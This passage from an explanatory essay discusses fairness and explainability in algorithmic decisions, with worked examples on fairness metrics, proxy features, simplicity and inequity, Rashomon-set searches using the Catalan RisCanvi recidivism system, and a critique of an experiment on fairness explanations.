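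This conflict between equalized odds and statistical parity is hard to avoid. If a share *p* of a group would repay, and the model approves a share *a* of those people and a share *b* of those who would not repay, the group's approval rate is *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*). When *p* differs between the groups but *a* and *b* do not, the approval rates can be equal only if *a* = *b*, which means that the model's decisions are unrelated to repayment. An organisation has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and it cannot get the answer from an explanation of the model. Equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct. Statistical parity makes more sense if the organisation distrusts its records, or thinks that past injustice caused the difference between the groups.

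### Fair decisions and fair explanations

A model's explanations can be unfair even when its decisions are fair. At a minimum, explanations should be equally accurate for every group. Suppose 90 percent of a bank's customers belong to a majority, and a surrogate model agrees with the bank's real model on 95 percent of them but only 80 percent of the minority. The overall agreement of 93.5 percent hides the fact that the surrogate is wrong four times as often for the minority. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that compare accuracy between groups and check whether similar people in each group get similar explanations. An inherently explainable model avoids the difference in accuracy because its explanation is the model itself.

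The framework in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) also requires that people who are alike in every way that matters for the decision receive the same explanations, or at least the same mix of explanations, whatever their group. In the paper's example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Both measures of fair decisions could miss this difference.

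Their framework applies the word "unfair" to the explanation, which can be confusing. If the model weighs debt differently for the two groups, reporting that difference makes an explanation accurate and useful, and the fault lies in the model. Popoola and Sheppard do separate the fairness of a model from the fairness of its explanations, and they argue that post hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They also want every group to be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, but they know of no existing measure for this.

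### What the model and the data can show

An explainable architecture shows how a model uses each feature. If the lender's points table subtracted two points from foreigners, anyone reading it would see this. But deleting that line would not necessarily make the table fair, because other features can be correlated with nationality. The table gives homeowners +1 point and renters −1. If 70 percent of foreigners rent and 30 percent of nationals do, housing alone makes the average foreigner's score 0.8 points lower than the average national's. The table shows that renters score two points less than homeowners, but calculating the gap between foreigners and nationals also requires data on how many people in each group rent.

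A model can use a protected trait and still be fair. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting success at college from standardised tests. Some students can afford coaching and can retake the test, so the same score may indicate different chances of success in different groups. A model can account for this only if it uses the group, for example through an interaction between score and group.

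Data analysis can also reveal problems with the labels. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, study RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will reoffend. They warn that some American and British systems are trained on records of new arrests, although police arrest some groups more readily than others. Suppose that 40 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 30 and 20 percent. A model trained on these records will reproduce the false difference, and an auditor who calculates error rates from the same records won't notice it.

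RisCanvi's labels count only people who return to prison under a new sentence within five years. This rule is difficult to apply because some people return for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to write a program that applies the legal rules, and its labels matched the official ones for every release from 2010 to 2015. Convictions are probably a better measure than arrests, but they don't completely remove the problem, since a crime the police never investigate can't lead to a conviction.

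The sample can also be skewed in ways that the model's coefficients don't show. Only 655 of the 17,542 releases in the dataset were of women, so estimates of the system's error rates are much less certain for women than for men.

### A proxy that exists only in combination

Two features can also reveal someone's group together when neither does so alone. Imagine a town whose residents are divided equally among northern renters, northern homeowners, southern renters and southern homeowners. They belong to two groups, as follows.

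| | Rents | Owns |
|---|---|---|
| North | Group B | Group A |
| South | Group A | Group B |

Half of the northerners, half of the southerners, half of the renters and half of the owners belong to group B, so an auditor who compares each feature separately with group membership will find no relationship. Together, however, the two features identify everyone's group. If north and renting are coded as 1, and south and owning as 0, group A is the *exclusive-or* of the two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

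A decision tree of depth two recovers the groups perfectly by testing the district and then, in each branch, the housing. An additive score with a cut-off cannot. If the score is *f*(district) + *g*(housing), then

score(north, rents) + score(south, owns) = score(north, owns) + score(south, rents),

because both sides contain the same four numbers. The left side is the total for the two kinds of people in group B, and the right side is the total for group A. If the cut-off separated the groups, both scores on one side of the equation would be above it and both on the other side would be below it, so the totals could not be equal. The best an additive score can do is to classify three of the four kinds of people correctly.

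An additive model can still lead to unfair decisions. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for living in the north and one for owning a home, and approves only those with both points. If half of group A has both points and half has neither, while everyone in group B has exactly one, the average score is 1 in each group. But the lender approves half of group A and nobody from group B. Although the score is additive, the cut-off makes approval depend on an interaction between region and home ownership.

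Comparing approval rates would expose this straight away, without any explanation of the model. Interaction analysis helps find the cause. An auditor can train a model to predict group membership from the lender's features and then split its output with the functional ANOVA. In this town, both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variance, so the auditor knows the lender should look at district and housing together. A greedy tree could miss the pair, and Shapley values for the loan decisions would show district and housing as two separate reasons. Real proxies are rarely this perfect, but the same method can find weaker ones.

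### Can simplicity itself be unfair?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can harm a disadvantaged group. One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 applicants from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group all have good grades. Sixty of the first group and 30 of the second wrote strong essays. In both groups, students with strong essays later average 90 in their exams and the others average 60. The college has 30 places and draws lots whenever applicants are tied.

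| Admission rule | Average exam result | Places for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 73.5 | 15 |
| Ignore essays but prefer the advantaged group | 78 | 0 |
| Read essays and treat the groups alike | 90 | 10 |
| First admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays | 90 | 30 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two general results, and the table contains an example of each. One is that for any simple rule, some more complicated rule does better on both counts. In the table, the last rule admits students with better exam results than the rule that ignores essays, and it admits more disadvantaged students. If the college then draws lots among everyone else, it does at least as well on both counts as it would by ignoring essays, for any number of places.

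The other result is that ignoring information can give a college a reason to discriminate. If the college reads the essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict their exam results any better. If it ignores the essays, advantaged applicants average 78 and disadvantaged ones 69, so a college that cares only about results gains by discriminating. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this with a study by Agan and Starr of laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks from employers grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess whether applicants had a record.

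The incentive can be strong because group membership can be more useful than a real qualification. Suppose applicants are suitable if they have at least two of three qualifications, and that 90 percent of the advantaged group and 10 percent of the disadvantaged group have each qualification, independently of the others. A college admits half of all applicants and can check only one fact about each. If it checks one of the qualifications, 91 percent of the people it admits are suitable, compared with 97 percent if it checks their group.

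These results depend on several assumptions:

- Someone's group makes no difference to the outcome once all the other features are known.
- The advantaged group's share of applicants rises at every step up in ability. A higher average is not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the advantaged group has the higher average (0.182 against 0.174), but adding group membership to a simple rule helps the disadvantaged group.
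- Simplifying means sorting people into categories and giving everyone in a category its average value. This covers small decision trees and models that drop features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave linear models as an open question.
- No two different collections of applicants happen to have exactly the same average, which rules out features that make no difference.

The theorem also doesn't show that a fuller model is fairer than a simple one. Reading the essays and treating the groups alike reduces the disadvantaged group's places from 15 to 10. The rule that does better on both counts puts a disadvantaged applicant ahead of an advantaged one with an equally good essay, which some laws forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan deliberately allow this, partly to work out what is lost under such laws. They also compare simple rules with the true relationship between features and outcomes, which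 nobody knows in practice. A complicated model trained on noisy or biased records may be no closer to it.

Rudin and colleagues reply that "understandable models have understandable flaws". Anyone who reads the college's simple rule can see that it ignores essays and propose putting them back. If a black box made poor use of the essays, people might never find out. Correcting the rule need not make it unreadable, since the winning rule in the table adds only one category.

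This reply is persuasive if someone is looking for the flaw. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people pricing apartments could read a model's coefficients and still overlooked its mistakes. Someone reading the college's rule would also need data on the essays to discover which group the rule harms by leaving them out. The college still has to compare groups to find the harm, although a readable rule makes it easier to correct.

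### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When many models are almost equally accurate (a Rashomon set), an organisation can search them for one that treats groups more equally. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that the fairest models in such sets are far fairer than models chosen at random, so organisations that look only at accuracy are likely to miss them. There can also be a legal reason to search. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that an organisation with a good justification for its model may still be liable if plaintiffs can show that a less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose.

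Singh and Castillo carried out such a search for RisCanvi. They used scoring systems with whole-number points for 43 features, such as age at first offence and level of education, and allowed only systems in which signs of rehabilitation never raise the risk score. After finding an accurate system, they looked for others whose training error was at most one percentage point higher, while minimising the largest gap in error rates between any two groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They repeated this from ten starting points and obtained 78 systems.

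They then gave each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produced, on the principle that doubt should favour the prisoner. The table shows the results, in percent, for 1,881 people released in 2019, whose data were not used to train the new models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. CatBoost is a form of boosted trees that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi.

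| | Balanced accuracy | False alarms | Missed reoffenders | Largest group gap, false alarms | Largest group gap, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3 | 5.2 | 84.3 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| CatBoost | 70.7 | 46.6 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Scoring systems before the search | 70.0 | 43.0 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 70.6 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

The readable systems are about as accurate as CatBoost, and their false alarms are spread more evenly. This doesn't show that readable models are fairer in general, because Singh and Castillo did not search for a fairer version of CatBoost.

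The search helped less on new people than on the training data. On the training data, the gaps fell from 30.1 and 15.7 points before the search to 14.2 and 8.9 points under the final policy. On the people released in 2019, however, the original scoring systems already had small gaps, and the gap for missed reoffenders did not change. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* mentions earlier theoretical work on the problem that a model which is fairer on the data used in the search may not be fairer on new people. The 2019 gaps are also uncertain, because only about 70 women were released that year if their share of releases was the same as in the whole dataset.

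A person's result may also depend on which of several equally good models the organisation happens to pick. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) points out that two models that are each wrong about 10 percent of people can disagree about as many as 20 percent, because their mistakes may fall on different people. The 78 scoring systems agreed much more than this worst case would suggest. Two systems picked at random gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off.

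Taking the lowest score settles these disagreements in the prisoner's favour, but it raises the share of reoffenders the system misses from 17.0 to 31.1 percent. It also makes the whole policy harder to explain. Each score still comes from a single readable table, but different people's scores come from different tables, and nobody could easily remember all 78.

This kind of search needs data on groups and outcomes but not explanations, so an organisation could also run it on black-box models. Explainability helps people choose among the candidate models afterwards, because prison staff can reject a model whose points make no sense to them.

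### Do explanations make decisions fairer?

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles from a 2022 search and sorted the articles' claims about explanations and fairness into seven types. Some articles make the general claim that explanations make AI fairer. Others claim more specifically that explanations help people to measure unfairness, trace its causes, reduce it, judge whether a system is fair, feel that it is fair, or adjust it to their own idea of fairness.

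Deck and colleagues conclude that many claims about the fairness benefits of explainability are vague, lack a moral argument for the kind of fairness they pursue, or overstate what explanation methods can do. For example, some articles treat a low importance score for sex or race as proof that a model is fair, even though the model may use other features as proxies for them. An auditor can check statistical parity from the decisions alone, without explanations. Making people *feel* that a system is fair is a doubtful aim, because people tend to judge fairness by whether they like the outcome. Deck and colleagues also cite several studies showing that developers can manipulate explanations to hide a model's bias.

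Explanations can, however, reveal one kind of unfairness that approval and error rates do not show. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a measure called *burden*, the average change that rejected people in a group would need to make to be accepted. Suppose a lender has the same rejection and error rates for two groups. If rejected applicants are typically one point short in the first group and five points short in the second, those in the second are much less likely to succeed next time. With an additive model, the lender can read these shortfalls directly from the scores.

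More recent research has tested whether explanations change people's decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole in cases based on real criminal records. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers made up the recommendations and charts so they could balance them across groups. Accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions, but participants treated different groups most equally when they saw the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that people decided more fairly with the charts than alone.

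The experiment's design offers a simpler explanation. Each person decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and the researchers measured the absolute size of each person's gap. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would be unbiased but would still produce gaps by chance, and these would be larger with fewer cases. With 8 cases, there are only two non-reoffenders from each ethnic group, so the gap in wrongly denied parole can only be 0, 50 or 100 points. The table compares the average gaps expected from coin tosses with those in the experiment, in percentage points.

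| | Coin toss | Gap between ethnic groups, parole wrongly denied | Gap between ethnic groups, parole wrongly granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (8 cases) | 37.5 | 39.6 | 34.4 |
| With recommendations (16 cases) | 27.3 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| With charts (32 cases) | 19.6 | 17.0 | 19.8 |

Chance alone could therefore produce most of the improvement. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found that the different numbers of cases had no significant effect, but this is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss figures. The experiment is weak evidence that the charts reduced anybody's bias.

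There is better evidence that explanations can help people detect bias in text classifiers. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), annotators used explanations of hate speech detectors to rate how biased the models seemed. With some explanation methods, including one that hides words and measures how the prediction changes, the ratings correlated strongly with the models' measured unfairness. Correcting such a bias takes more care because, as Deck and colleagues note, hateful language differs according to the group it targets. A developer who makes a detector ignore every mention of a group could therefore leave some groups less protected than before.
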